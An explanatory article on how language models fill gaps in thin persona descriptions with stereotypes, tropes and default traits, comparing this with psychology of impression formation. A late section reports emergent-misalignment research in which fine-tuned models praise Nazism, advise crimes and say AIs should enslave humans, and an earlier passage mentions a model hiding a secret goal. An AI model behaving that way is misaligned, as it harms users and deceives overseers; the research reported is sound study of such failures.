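# Stereotypes and tropes in language models given thin persona descriptions

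## What a persona description says and what it leaves open

A persona description is text that tells a language model which character, or persona, to speak as. The persona may be a simulated person answering a survey, a figure from a novel, or the AI assistant that most people meet when they open a chat program. Persona descriptions are usually short. For example, "You are a nurse from Ohio" is a complete description. It specifies an occupation and a state but leaves open the nurse's age, temper, debts and opinion of the governor. The model will still produce an opinion of the governor if a user asks for one.

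That opinion may come from a stereotype, meaning a trait ascribed to a person because of a group they belong to. People judge strangers this way when they have little information, and a model given a *thin* description has very little. A thin description states a few facts, often only group labels such as nationality, race, sex, age, occupation or party. A *rich* description states much that is particular to the individual, so it seems natural to expect less stereotyping.

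### How a model takes on a character

A language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each possible next token is. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ … wₙ are the tokens so far and wₙ₊₁ is the next one. To produce text, a computer draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation.

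Developers train a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust a model until it predicts a huge collection of books, news articles, code and forum posts well. This produces a base model, which continues whatever document it receives. Documents are full of people talking, so continuing them well means predicting how people of many different sorts talk. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) likens the model to an author who has to keep each character's psychology in mind. In post-training, developers train the base model further on dialogues between a user and an assistant, reinforcing helpful and accurate replies and discouraging harmful ones. The result is the chat model, and its default character is the views and manner it shows when nobody has assigned it a persona.

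A base model takes on a persona when the document it is continuing contains one. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) gives a minimal example. The prompt is a Reddit thread with the title, the opening post and the replies so far, each under a username. It contains no instructions and ends right after the name of the user to simulate, and the model continues from there.

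Application developers usually put a chat model's persona description in the system prompt, a block of text that comes before the conversation and that users normally don't see. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers who build on current Claude models, recommends setting a role there and adds that "even a single sentence makes a difference". The sample sentence describes a coding assistant that specialises in Python and gives no other details.

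Developers can also train a persona into a model. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defined a character in a constitution of 35 articles, on matters such as honesty, wellbeing and power, and trained models on assistant responses that express that character. It left out the system prompt so that the models would learn the character from the responses alone. In ordinary use, prompting comes on top of training, so a chat model playing a bus driver has already been post-trained as an assistant.

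### One bus driver at four depths

*More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) tests whether fuller descriptions make a model's opinions more varied. It describes 20 invented people at four levels of detail, each containing the one below. Anyone can be described at the same four levels. Here is an invented bus driver at the lowest level, with only an occupation.

> You are a city bus driver.

A thin persona description leaves nearly everything open, including whether the person is a man or a woman and which country and decade they live in. The next level of detail adds a name and the usual demographic labels.

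> You are Ray Pruitt, a 52-year-old white man who drives a city bus in Toledo, Ohio.

Many readers will already have a picture of Ray, although the sentence does not mention whether he is married, how he votes, or whether he likes driving a bus. A description with about 60 words of attributes answers some of these questions.

> You are Ray Pruitt, a 52-year-old white man who drives a city bus in Toledo, Ohio. You finished high school and one year of community college. Your household income is about $58,000. You are divorced, with one adult daughter. You are Catholic but attend Mass only at Christmas and Easter. You usually vote Republican. You belong to the transit workers' union.

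The description leaves open why Ray, a union man, votes Republican, whether he gets on with his daughter, whether he is funny, and what he does on his day off. At the most detailed level, Yao adds a life story of about 150 words. Ray's might read like this:

> You grew up over your parents' dry-cleaning shop and worked the counter until it closed in 1993. You drove a delivery van for a bakery, then took the transit authority's exam on a dare from your brother-in-law. You have had the same route for eleven years and know the regulars by their stops. You and your ex-wife still split your daughter's car insurance. You vote Republican mostly over taxes, but you backed the school levy twice and argued about it at the union hall. In the evenings you repair accordions, a trade your grandfather taught you. You gave up cigarettes after a heart scare in 2021, but you still drink coffee. You dislike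 talking on the phone and answer most messages with one word. You worry that the city will cut the night routes, because the night riders have no other way to get to work.

The life story makes Ray a specific person, but it doesn't include his views on abortion, immigration, vaccines or whether most people can be trusted, which a pollster would ask about. We also can't tell from it whether he would lend his brother-in-law money.

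*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) lists dozens of attributes that even a coarse description of a person could cover, including sleep quality, appetite for risk, caregiving duties, meal habits and the structure of their social network. The one-sentence description of Ray that includes the labels specifies only age group, gender, country and occupation.

Length is also a poor guide to how much a description reveals about the individual. The 60-word version is four times as long as the one-sentence version, but most of what it adds is group labels: divorced, Catholic, Republican, union member. Nobody could guess the accordions from Ray's labels, and researchers call such facts individuating detail. His votes for the school levy are individuating too, and they are not what his party label would lead a reader to expect.

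### What can go into a gap

When a conversation reaches something the persona description leaves out, the model fills it in. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) reports that a model given only minimal attributes, such as age, gender and occupation, still produces a character with a distinctive personality.

The model makes up Ray's details as the conversation calls for them, though, rather than settling on a complete Ray in advance. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. When a player asks a chat program to think of an object and then tries to guess it, the program produces each answer to fit the earlier ones, without having picked an object at the start. If the player gives up, asks for the object, and then regenerates the reply, the program will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. Personas work the same way. Whether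 Ray has a sister is undecided until somebody asks, and the answer then becomes part of the text that later answers have to fit.

A thin description need not produce stereotyped answers. Real bus drivers vary a great deal, and if a perfect predictor of bus drivers were asked the same question a thousand times, its answers would vary as theirs do. Stereotyping is a problem when a model's answers vary less than real people's do, or center on views that are not typical of the group.

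Four different things can fill a gap in a persona description, and interpreting much of the later evidence depends on telling them apart. Suppose a researcher gives a model the one-sentence description of Ray, including the labels, and asks Ray what he did on Saturday.

| What fills the gap | A possible answer | How a researcher might recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Group stereotype | Watched football with a few beers | It changes with the label: a cardiologist in Boston gets a different Saturday |
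| Fictional trope | Talked a runaway teenager on the last bus into phoning home | It matches stock scenes from films and novels better than the Saturdays of real drivers |
| The model's default character | Read a thought-provoking book and reflected on the value of community | It stays much the same whoever the persona is |
| Arbitrary invention | Drove to Sandusky to look at a used canoe | It differs when the model answers the question again |

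*PersonaFactory* (2026) has models rewrite users' messages in the voice of a persona. One persona is a 33-year-old recruiter for financial technology firms. In this persona's voice, a message about baking a pie mentions "KPIs" of flavour and includes a question about whether grandmother's name on the tin counts as an asset on the ledger. The original message had no business vocabulary. The recruiter's profile does mention a habit of keeping finance terms in English, so the description contributed to this, but the model still applied the language of the occupation to an unrelated subject.

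A trope is a stock character, trait or plot turn that recurs in fiction and journalism. Marks and colleagues began a Claude Opus 4 reply with a private thought in which the assistant reminds itself not to reveal its secret goal, and left the goal blank. The model gave the goal as making paperclips, a familiar goal for rogue AIs in stories about AI takeover.

The default character is easiest to see when a model only partly adopts a role. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, assigned roles to Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, open-weight models well behind the strongest of late 2026. When a role was close to an assistant's own work, such as lawyer or researcher, the models typically took on the job but still introduced themselves as language models, for example as one that could offer legal advice.

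Arbitrary invention is the hardest of the four categories to identify. A Claude model running a small vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person and that it was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie. Nothing before this called for those clothes. Marks and colleagues think the claim to a human body comes from pretraining, where most speakers are human. A blazer and tie are also what a stereotypical businessman wears, so this invention may be less arbitrary than it looks. The categories overlap in other cases too. A gruff bus driver with a heart of gold is both a stereotype and a trope, and a model that strongly favours one answer will repeat an arbitrary invention as consistently as a stereotype.

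Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, made part of the distinction measurable. They study what models assume about a user who has revealed three facts, and they sort each claim a model makes into four classes. A grounded claim restates what the user revealed, and a reasonable claim goes one common-sense step further. A stereotype claim relies on demographic or occupational expectations instead of evidence about the individual, and a fabricated claim has no basis. A claim that goes beyond the evidence counts against the model even if it is true of the user, because the model had no information to support it. The scheme has no class for tropes or the default character, so a high count of fabrications could include many claims that come from either.

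### Where people use personas, and how studies describe them

Survey simulation is one large use of persona descriptions. A researcher writes descriptions of a few hundred respondents, has a model answer the same questions as each of them, and treats the answers as a cheap substitute for a poll. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, tested this for the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and found that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. Political campaigns are another market. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) discusses simulated focus groups in which a campaign could question hundreds or thousands of artificial voters. Yao names two companies, Synthetic Users and Simile, that sell simulations of this general kind.

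Role-play also uses persona descriptions. On Character.ai, users fill in a sheet about a character, with some sample dialogue, and then chat with that character. The blogger guive, in *Alignment Fine-tuning is Character Writing*, puts the typical length of this material at around 300 words. Every AI assistant is also a persona, described partly in a system prompt and partly in training data.

Thin descriptions are often deliberate. *Using AI for User Representation* (2025) examined 83 prompts that researchers used to generate personas with language models. The researchers often asked for concise descriptions, and most of the prompts generated a single persona instead of a varied set.

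Published experiments can be vague about who their personas are. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviews 63 peer-reviewed studies published in leading AI and language-processing venues between January 2023 and April 2025. Some of these studies use very thin descriptions, such as "Your race is Black", "You are a conservative person", or "I am a woman. I have 2 kids." Some address the model as "you", while others write in the first person, list preferences, draw on real chat logs, or paste in a row of survey data.

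In 27 of the 63 studies, the personas stand for an undifferentiated general population, and only 22 studies discuss whether their personas are representative. Thirty mention no demographic attribute in the main text. Some of these omissions are reasonable, since a study of film characters may not need census categories. Among the studies that do name attributes, gender (25 studies), age (19) and race or ethnicity (17) are the most common, while disability appears in five and veteran status in one. Batzner and colleagues also judged that 38 studies used fully constructed settings, unlike the way people talk to these systems. Checking the personas is often impossible because some of the public repositories contain only a few examples.

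The review covers only papers with the word "persona" in the title or abstract and excludes preprints, so it will have missed work in marketing and social science that uses other terms. Still, it gives reason for caution when comparing results in this field. One study's persona may be a single label and another's a whole survey record, so two findings may seem to conflict only because the descriptions were different.

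### The question and three explanations

What does a model fill in when a persona description leaves details out? Are those details stereotyped in the way that people's judgements of strangers can be? Does a fuller description change this?

One explanation is that the prompt includes so little about Ray that the model falls back on what is typical of bus drivers, white men and Republicans. If so, a fuller description should fix this. Another is that the model treats a label such as "Republican" as an instruction to sound like a typical member of that group, in which case adding the detail about accordions may help less than deleting the label. A third is that training gives a chat model default views and a default manner, which appear in its answers whatever the prompt contains.

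## How people judge someone they know little about

Researchers compare language models' stereotyping with psychologists' findings on how people make snap judgements of strangers. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, takes its definition of stereotyping from a 1990 psychology chapter. Some of the psychological findings are disputed, so comparisons based on them may be unreliable.

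### From category to individual

In the chapter *A Continuum of Impression Formation, from Category-Based to Individuating Processes*, Fiske and Neuberg (1990) propose the continuum model. It holds that people's ways of forming impressions range from judging a stranger entirely by category, such as sex or occupation, to adding up the stranger's particular attributes. Where a judgement falls on this continuum depends mainly on what information the perceiver has and how much the perceiver cares.

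Suppose Ray Pruitt, the bus driver from Toledo, moves in next door to a retired teacher. According to the model, she judges him in steps.

1. She sees a white man in his fifties in a transit uniform and categorises him almost instantly. Her beliefs and feelings about such men come with the category.
2. If Ray doesn't matter to her, she stops here and keeps her first impression. If they have to share a driveway, she has a reason to go on.
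3. She pays attention to what else she can learn about him, provided she has the time and energy.
4. She tries to fit what she learns into the category she already has, because that is easier than starting again. Ray leaves for work at half past four in the morning, which suits a bus driver well enough.
5. The accordion music coming through the wall doesn't fit. She looks for a better category, which might be a subtype ("musical bus driver"), somebody she knows who resembles him, or a different group altogether.
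6. If no category works, she adds up Ray's attributes one at a time, and "bus driver" becomes just one item in the sum.

She can voice an opinion of Ray at any of these points, and she may return to the third step if she learns a new fact. Most encounters with strangers end early, which is why the category matters so much in this model. *Re-examining dominance of categories in impression formation* (2018) presents the model's first two premises as predictions that category information will generally have more influence than other information, and that the balance will depend heavily on how well the other details fit the category.

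*Category-based and attribute-based reactions to others* (Fiske, Neuberg and colleagues, 1987) reports two early experiments on job labels. In one, participants rated how likeable they found various occupations and traits, each in isolation, and in a later session evaluated people described by an occupation and several traits. Participants were judging by category if their opinion of the whole person followed their earlier rating of the occupation, and by attributes if it followed their ratings of the traits. The correlations supported a continuum between the two. In the other experiment, participants thought aloud. Without prompting, they checked whether the traits fitted the job, and they used the traits more when the combination was hard to categorise.

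### One relevant detail

Although people start from the category in the continuum model, a single fact about the person can sometimes cancel the category's influence. Locksley, Borgida, Brekke and Hepburn reported an early example in 1980, involving sex stereotypes about assertiveness. Once people knew how a particular man or woman had behaved in a relevant situation, that person's sex made little difference to how assertive they judged him or her to be.

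This effect can be narrow. A detail about someone can correct how people rate a trait while the stereotype still shapes their predictions about behaviour. *Making Sense of People* (Thagard and Kunda, 1997) describes a later experiment that Kunda ran with two other colleagues on a construction worker and an accountant. People generally expect the construction worker to be more aggressive. After learning that each man had failed to react to an insult, participants rated them as equally unaggressive, but still thought the construction worker was more likely to punch somebody or curse.

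Something similar could happen with a rich persona description. A reader who knows that Ray is a Republican who voted twice for the school levy might judge his views on school funding by those votes, but still judge his views on immigration by the label "Republican".

Across many studies, relevant details about a person affect how people judge them much more than group membership does. Rubinstein and Jussim (2025), in *How and When Do Individuating Information and Social Category Information Influence Implicit Judgments...*, cite a large meta-analysis of people's stated judgements. Details about the individual that were highly relevant to the judgement had an average effect of r = .71, even though participants also knew the person's group. Group membership had an average effect of r = .25 when participants had no details about the individual. Squaring r gives the share of variation explained,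 which is about 50% and 6% respectively.

That contrast somewhat overstates the influence of individuating detail. The .71 covers only details chosen because they bear directly on the question, and most of what we know about a person doesn't bear on most questions about them. A label can also be the most relevant fact available. In *The use of stereotypes and individuating information in political person perception*, Crawford, Jussim and colleagues (2011) found that people gave priority to whatever was narrowly relevant to the judgement, whether a person's party or their position on an issue.

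Stated judgements are also the easiest kind to correct. Much of Rubinstein and Jussim's review concerns implicit judgements, which researchers usually infer from how fast people sort words and faces into paired categories. Relevant detail generally reduced stereotyping on these tests as well. In some studies it reversed the stereotype, but in others a weaker version survived clear evidence against it. General liking or disliking of a group usually changed little or not at all.

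### Labels and details weighed together

Kunda and Thagard proposed a rival account in 1996. In their theory, the label has no special status, and people take in labels, traits and behaviour at the same time, with each piece of information affecting how they interpret the rest.

Thagard and Kunda explain the theory as a network in which every concept is a node. A positive link joins two concepts that go together, such as "loving" and "kind", and a negative link joins two that clash, such as "loving" and "hateful". Forming an impression means accepting some concepts about a person and rejecting others. Accepting both concepts or rejecting both satisfies a positive link, and accepting only one satisfies a negative link. Each link has a weight, and the best impression is the one that satisfies links with the greatest total weight.

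Finding that impression exactly is computationally intractable in general, so their program, IMP, approximates it. The perceiver's observations feed activation into the network, and the program then repeatedly updates all the nodes at once. An active node raises the activation of nodes it is positively linked to and lowers that of nodes it is negatively linked to. When the activations stop changing, the nodes above a threshold make up the impression.

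A 1980 study found that people interpreted a push as violent when a Black person did it and as a jovial shove when a White person did. In a network model of this finding, "pushed someone" activates both "violent push" and "jovial shove". "Black" activates the stereotyped trait "aggressive", which strengthens "violent push", and that in turn suppresses "jovial shove". "White" has no link to "aggressive", so the violent reading gets less support.

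A stereotype can change how people interpret a detail. For example, a reader told that Ray answers most messages with one word may think he is gruff if he is a bus driver, but busy if he is a surgeon. Adding a detail to a description therefore won't necessarily counter the stereotype.

The network also explains the result for the construction worker. "Unaggressive" cancels one part of the stereotype, but participants still see the man as working class, and they associate punching and cursing with the working class. Thagard and Kunda argue that the continuum model gives no reason for trait ratings and predictions to differ in this way. Defenders of the continuum model reply that it is also compatible with parallel processing, so the two accounts may be more similar than they seem.

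The continuum model attributes much human stereotyping to a lack of interest or effort. The teacher next door, for example, never finds out about the accordions because she never asks. A language model, however, computes its next token from the whole prompt, including the accordions. If the Ray it writes still sounds like any other bus driver, human inattention is a poor explanation, and Kunda and Thagard's network is the better analogy.

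### Details that have nothing to do with the question

Irrelevant facts may also weaken a judgement. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley named this the dilution effect in 1981, and Zukier repeated the finding in 1982. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) describes the basic result. Participants who learned only that a student studied either 3 or 31 hours a week made strong predictions about the student's grades. Other participants also learned facts that a separate group had judged useless for predicting grades, such as how many plants the student kept. Their predictions were closer to the average, sometimes much closer.

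The original explanation was that people judge by resemblance. Someone who studies three hours a week closely matches most people's picture of a failing student. Adding that this person plays tennis and looks after houseplants weakens the match, although neither hobby has any bearing on grades.

Tetlock and Boettger tested whether people dilute less when they have to justify their predictions to others. They recruited 160 undergraduates. For the irrelevant facts, they used only those that at least 80% of a separate group had rated as having no predictive value, such as that the student being judged described himself as cheerful. Participants who expected to justify their predictions diluted more. They used more of the information they had, but were no better at telling which of it was useful.

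Dilution also occurs without a person to judge. In a 1975 experiment by Shanteau, participants estimated which of two boxes an experimenter was drawing beads from. Box A was 70% white and 30% red, and box B was the reverse. After two white beads, the average estimate for box A was 69.3%. The experimenter then drew one white and one red, which cancel each other out, and then another white and another red. The estimates fell to 64.0% and then 60.6%. If the boxes were equally likely at the start, the correct answer was the same all three times:

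0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 84%

The version with students and grades has not held up as well. In *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022) ran a preregistered replication, meaning they fixed their plan before collecting data. With 796 participants, they found no dilution in grade predictions. Their sample was much larger than Tetlock and Boettger's, which had ten students in each condition, so their result deserves more weight on this task.

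Peters and Rothbart (2000), in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, offer a reason why results might vary. In two experiments, they found that the effect of irrelevant facts depended on how typical of the category they made the person seem. Atypical facts diluted the prediction, while typical ones could strengthen it. If they are right, telling someone that Ray repairs accordions should weaken their expectations of him as a bus driver, and telling them that he drinks a lot of coffee may strengthen those expectations, though neither fact is evidence about how he votes.

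Assumptions about conversation may also contribute. People usually assume that a speaker mentions things for a reason, and *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes part of the effect to this assumption. A participant told about the houseplants may reasonably suppose that the experimenter thinks they matter.

### Which traits become stereotypes, and how accurate they are

None of this explains why a group gets one stereotype and not another. Bordalo, Coffman, Gennaioli and Shleifer, in *Stereotypes* (2016), give a formula. The representativeness of a trait t for a group G is the share of the group that has the trait, divided by the share of a comparison group that has it:

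R(t, G) = P(t | G) / P(t | comparison group)

Their theory is that people overestimate how common a trait is in a group when this ratio is high. One example is the stereotype that the Irish have red hair. About 10% of Irish people do, against about 1% of people worldwide, which gives a ratio of 10. Red hair therefore comes to mind quickly, although most Irish people don't have it. The result also depends on the comparison group. If the Irish are compared with the Scots, among whom red hair is also common, the ratio falls close to 1.

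A group's most representative trait can therefore be quite different from its most common one. Suppose that 8% of bus drivers and 2% of other adults go bowling every week, and that 90% of both groups watch television. The ratio of drivers' rate to other adults' rate is 4 for bowling and 1 for television. Someone who describes a bus driver by representativeness will therefore say that he bowls, even though a driver picked at random is much more likely to watch television.

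In this theory a stereotype exaggerates a real difference, though people have long argued about how accurate stereotypes are. Jussim, in *Stereotypes and Person Perception*, argues that many are fairly accurate and that using an accurate one improves judgements of individuals when little else is known. In Jussim's view, people should usually ignore the stereotype when they have clear and relevant facts about the individual, combine the two when the facts are ambiguous, and use the stereotype as their best guess when they have no facts. Jussim reads the research as showing that people come close to doing this, and that stereotypes bias judgements of individuals only slightly.

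One of Jussim's examples is a 1998 study by Brodt and Ross of two college dormitories, one with a "preppie" reputation and one with a "hippie" reputation. Students from elsewhere on campus saw a photograph of each resident, learned which dormitory the resident lived in, and predicted the resident's habits and attitudes, such as whether they would prefer a vegetarian restaurant or a hamburger joint. Predictions that agreed with the dormitory's reputation were right 66% of the time, compared with 43% for those that went against it.

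When students went against the reputation, they would have been right more often if they had trusted it. If each question had two possible answers, as the restaurant question does, the stereotyped answer would have been right in 57% of those cases.

Dormitory reputations are a favourable case for the general argument, however, because they concern small groups on the same campus, and many residents may have chosen a dormitory because it suited them. The accuracy of one stereotype is also little evidence for the accuracy of another, and Jussim accepts that an inaccurate one will usually make judgements worse. Even a correct belief about an average can mislead when someone applies it to every member of a group. At 66% accuracy, about a third of the predictions are still wrong, and those errors fall on the residents who differ from their dormitory's reputation.

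This last objection matters most for simulated people. A pollster who wants one best guess about Ray may do well to guess the typical answer for his group, but a simulated sample of bus drivers has to disagree with each other as much as real ones do. Zhong and colleagues make the related point that a model can match a group's average well while being wrong about every individual in the same direction.

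### Imagining being someone else

In most of these experiments, people judge another person. A model given a persona description has to speak as the person described, and a human study by Kambhatla and colleagues (2022) comes much closer to this task. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) describes the study and reuses its prompt with language models.

Kambhatla and colleagues recruited Black and White participants across the United States, with an average age of 30, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant wrote one description as themselves and another as a member of the other racial group, with the instruction "Imagine you are [race] and describe yourself." Of the four resulting sets of descriptions, those by White people imagining being Black contained the most stereotypes and generalisations.

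Lack of knowledge is one plausible reason. People know thousands of facts about themselves but have to invent an imagined self, so they may draw on their beliefs about the group. The instruction could also have had this effect because it changes only the writer's race, and a cooperative participant may conclude that the description should be about race. A White participant who wrote "I'm an accountant and I like hiking" would have described many real Black Americans, but might have worried about ignoring the instruction. The study can't separate these two explanations, and the same problem arises with prompts for language models.

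### Three predictions for models

If models fill gaps the way people do, they should stereotype more when given less information. A model told only "You are a city bus driver" should rely more on general beliefs about bus drivers than a model given one driver's life story. To test this properly, researchers need to compare the models' answers with those of real bus drivers.

Relevant detail should reduce stereotyping. The human evidence is strongest on this point, but the construction worker case suggests that a detail may reduce stereotyping only on the question it addresses. A model told about Ray's votes for the school levy should give less stereotyped answers about school funding, but its answers about abortion may be just as stereotyped as before.

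Irrelevant detail should dilute stereotyping, so the accordions should make Ray's politics less predictable even though they are not evidence about his politics. This prediction, which researchers have also tested on models, has the weakest support from human studies. Since the replication failed, a model that shows no dilution can hardly be called unlike people. Peters and Rothbart's results suggest that a more precise test would compare irrelevant details that are typical of the group with ones that are not.

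## The view that missing detail is filled with stereotypes

The simplest explanation for stereotyped personas is that the model has too little information. Guive Assadi argues for this in the blog post *Alignment Fine-tuning is Character Writing*. While working on a story, Assadi described its main character in 300 words and prompted a language model to answer messages as she would. The description mentioned that she was half French, and in reply to the first message the character started talking about wine and cheese, "apropos of nothing".

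Assadi then put the full text of the story into the prompt, and the model could now answer as the character would in many situations, including some far removed from the plot. Assadi concludes that nobody, however skilled, can do convincing character work from 300 words, and that a writer or model with so little to go on can only fall back on crude stereotypes. Every description of Ray Pruitt, the invented bus driver from Toledo, is shorter than 300 words, so all of them are too thin by this standard.

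This is one writer's informal trial. Assadi published the prompts but doesn't name the models, say how often they answered, or report anyone else's opinion of the results. The two prompts also differed in more than length, since a story presumably shows its heroine talking and acting, which a description may not. The trial is still a useful starting point because many people would expect its result, and there is a precise account of how a model might produce it.

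### A weighted average over characters

In this account, the model's answer to a question depends on which characters the description could fit and what each of them would reply:

P(answer | description) = Σ P(answer | character) × P(character | description)

The sum runs over all the characters the model can produce. Each character's chance of giving the answer counts in proportion to how well that character fits the description.

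Suppose the description is only "You are a city bus driver", and a pollster asks whether the driver supports a school levy. This example uses invented numbers and, to keep the arithmetic short, assumes there are only three kinds of bus driver.

| Kind of driver | Share of drivers | Chance of saying yes | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes Democratic | 45% | 80% | 36% |
| Votes Republican | 35% | 30% | 10.5% |
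| Doesn't vote | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| All drivers | 100% | | 56.5% |

The model should say yes in 56.5% of conversations. If the description adds that the driver votes Republican, only the second row applies and the figure drops to 30%. If it also says that he backed the levy twice, most of the probability shifts to the minority of Republicans who like school levies, and the model should nearly always say yes.

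*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* gives the same formula as an integral, with the speaker's emotions, beliefs and goals in place of "character". *R$^2$A* (2026) calls the two factors persona selection and persona realization. It adds that the formula describes a model's behaviour, and that a model need not select and realize a persona in separate steps.

According to *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, a program that predicts text behaves like this because a speaker's traits, values and style persist from one document to the next, so working out who is speaking makes the next words easier to predict.

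Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a version of the formula. They filled prompts with up to 128 examples of a speaker answering yes or no when asked whether a statement was something they would say. The answers fitted a particular persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. By Bayes' rule, each example should raise the odds of that persona:

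log odds after the examples = log odds before + log [P(examples | persona) / P(examples | any other character)]

A few examples hardly changed the answers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With more examples, the answers shifted quickly towards the persona and then levelled off, following the S-shaped curve that the equation implies. Predictions for data left out of the fitting correlated with the model's answer probabilities at r = .98, averaged over five personas. Bigelow and colleagues also tested two other models of similar size. All three are far smaller and weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

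This is good evidence that small models update on what a prompt reveals about the speaker. It doesn't show which characters the words "half French" elicit, because the prompts contained a persona's answers but no description of it.

### The persona selection model

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues set out the persona selection model, a theory of AI assistants based on the same idea. According to this theory, a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AI systems. The theory also holds that post-training then refines the model's version of one persona, the Assistant, which is mainly who users talk to. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to earlier writers and are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour it explains.

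The theory predicts that training on an example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response to that input. In one case that Marks and colleagues cite, training a model to use archaic names for birds also led it to give the number of US states as 38. The archaic names suggest a nineteenth-century speaker, who would have given that number.

This resembles Assadi's result, where one fact about the heroine brought in other traits that go with it. Common characters would also have an advantage. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) points out that in the usual picture of a pretrained model as a mixture of characters, the mixture isn't uniform. When a description does little to separate the candidates, the ones that were already likely stay ahead.

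### Bad code and villains

Emergent misalignment is the best-known evidence for the persona selection model. It happens when developers train a model to do something bad in one narrow area and the model starts to behave badly in many others.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no comment. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended. But in answer to ordinary questions unrelated to code, it also praised Nazi ideology, gave violent advice, and asserted that AIs should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. After the same training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time.

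These rates depend heavily on the questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) notes that the rate for insecure code was 6% on a wider set of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

A control experiment links the effect to character. Betley and colleagues trained another model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for the security holes, for example to teach a class. That model didn't become broadly misaligned. A programmer who puts a security hole in someone's app is probably careless or malicious, while one who supplies an example to a teacher is being helpful. Since the code is identical, the difference must come from what the request implies about the person writing the code. The effect also appeared in a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, so it doesn't depend on post-training.

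The resulting character is a stock one. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, describe the answers as "stereotypically malicious". They trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance and asked it for ten quick ways to make money. Its first three suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money. They also trained a version of the reasoning model o3-mini by rewarding it for insecure code, and its private reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona.

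Wang and colleagues then looked in GPT-4o for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", controlled the misalignment more strongly than any other. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in models trained on bad data. According to Marks and colleagues, the same feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the origins of similar features in four open-weight models and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

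People who think that models fill gaps with stereotypes can cite this as strong evidence. The training data show only that the assistant writes bad code or gives bad advice, but the trained model acts like a complete villain, apparently based on the villains that people write about.

One objection is that the theory would have fitted the opposite result just as well. Most people who write insecure code are badly trained or in a hurry, so if GPT-4o had stayed polite and only become sloppy, that too would have looked like a sensible inference about its character. The objection has some force against the main result, because researchers proposed the explanation after seeing it, but less against the control, where changing only the stated purpose of the code changed how the model behaved elsewhere.

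The other possibility is that broad misalignment is a side effect of training and involves no inference about character. Training changes whatever internal settings help with the narrow task, and some of those settings also affect unrelated behaviour. Nadaf tested the two accounts on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any harmful training, Nadaf had the model process identical responses under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The differences in internal activity were similar across four unrelated subjects, which suggests that the model has a general representation of a reckless speaker. When Nadaf blocked that representation throughout harmful training, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

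These results favour the inference account, but they have problems. Blocking the representation also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Nadaf extracted the representation from a chat model, so it may not come from pretraining. The crucial control also failed in Nadaf's runs. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, while models trained on the same code with an educational purpose did so 4.5 to 8.0% of the time. Qwen2.5-14B is a small model in which the effect is weak, so this failure doesn't overturn the result for GPT-4o, but it does mean the clearest evidence for inference about character hasn't appeared in every model.

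### What a perfect sampler would do

Even if the inference account is entirely right, it doesn't predict stereotypes. A perfect predictor would vary its answers as real people do, so a lack of information should make the personas more varied. Given only "half French", it should produce many different women, few of whom would mention cheese in their first message.

It is also not an error if two runs invent conflicting details from the same few traits. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* points out that each run has drawn a different person from the many who fit those traits.

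A single reply therefore can't show whether a model stereotypes. If one half-French woman in twenty would mention wine or cheese in answer to Assadi's message, a perfect sampler would also do so about once in every twenty tries. To detect a stereotype, Assadi would have needed to restart the conversation many times and count the mentions. Five in a hundred conversations would match the real rate, so sixty would be a stereotype.

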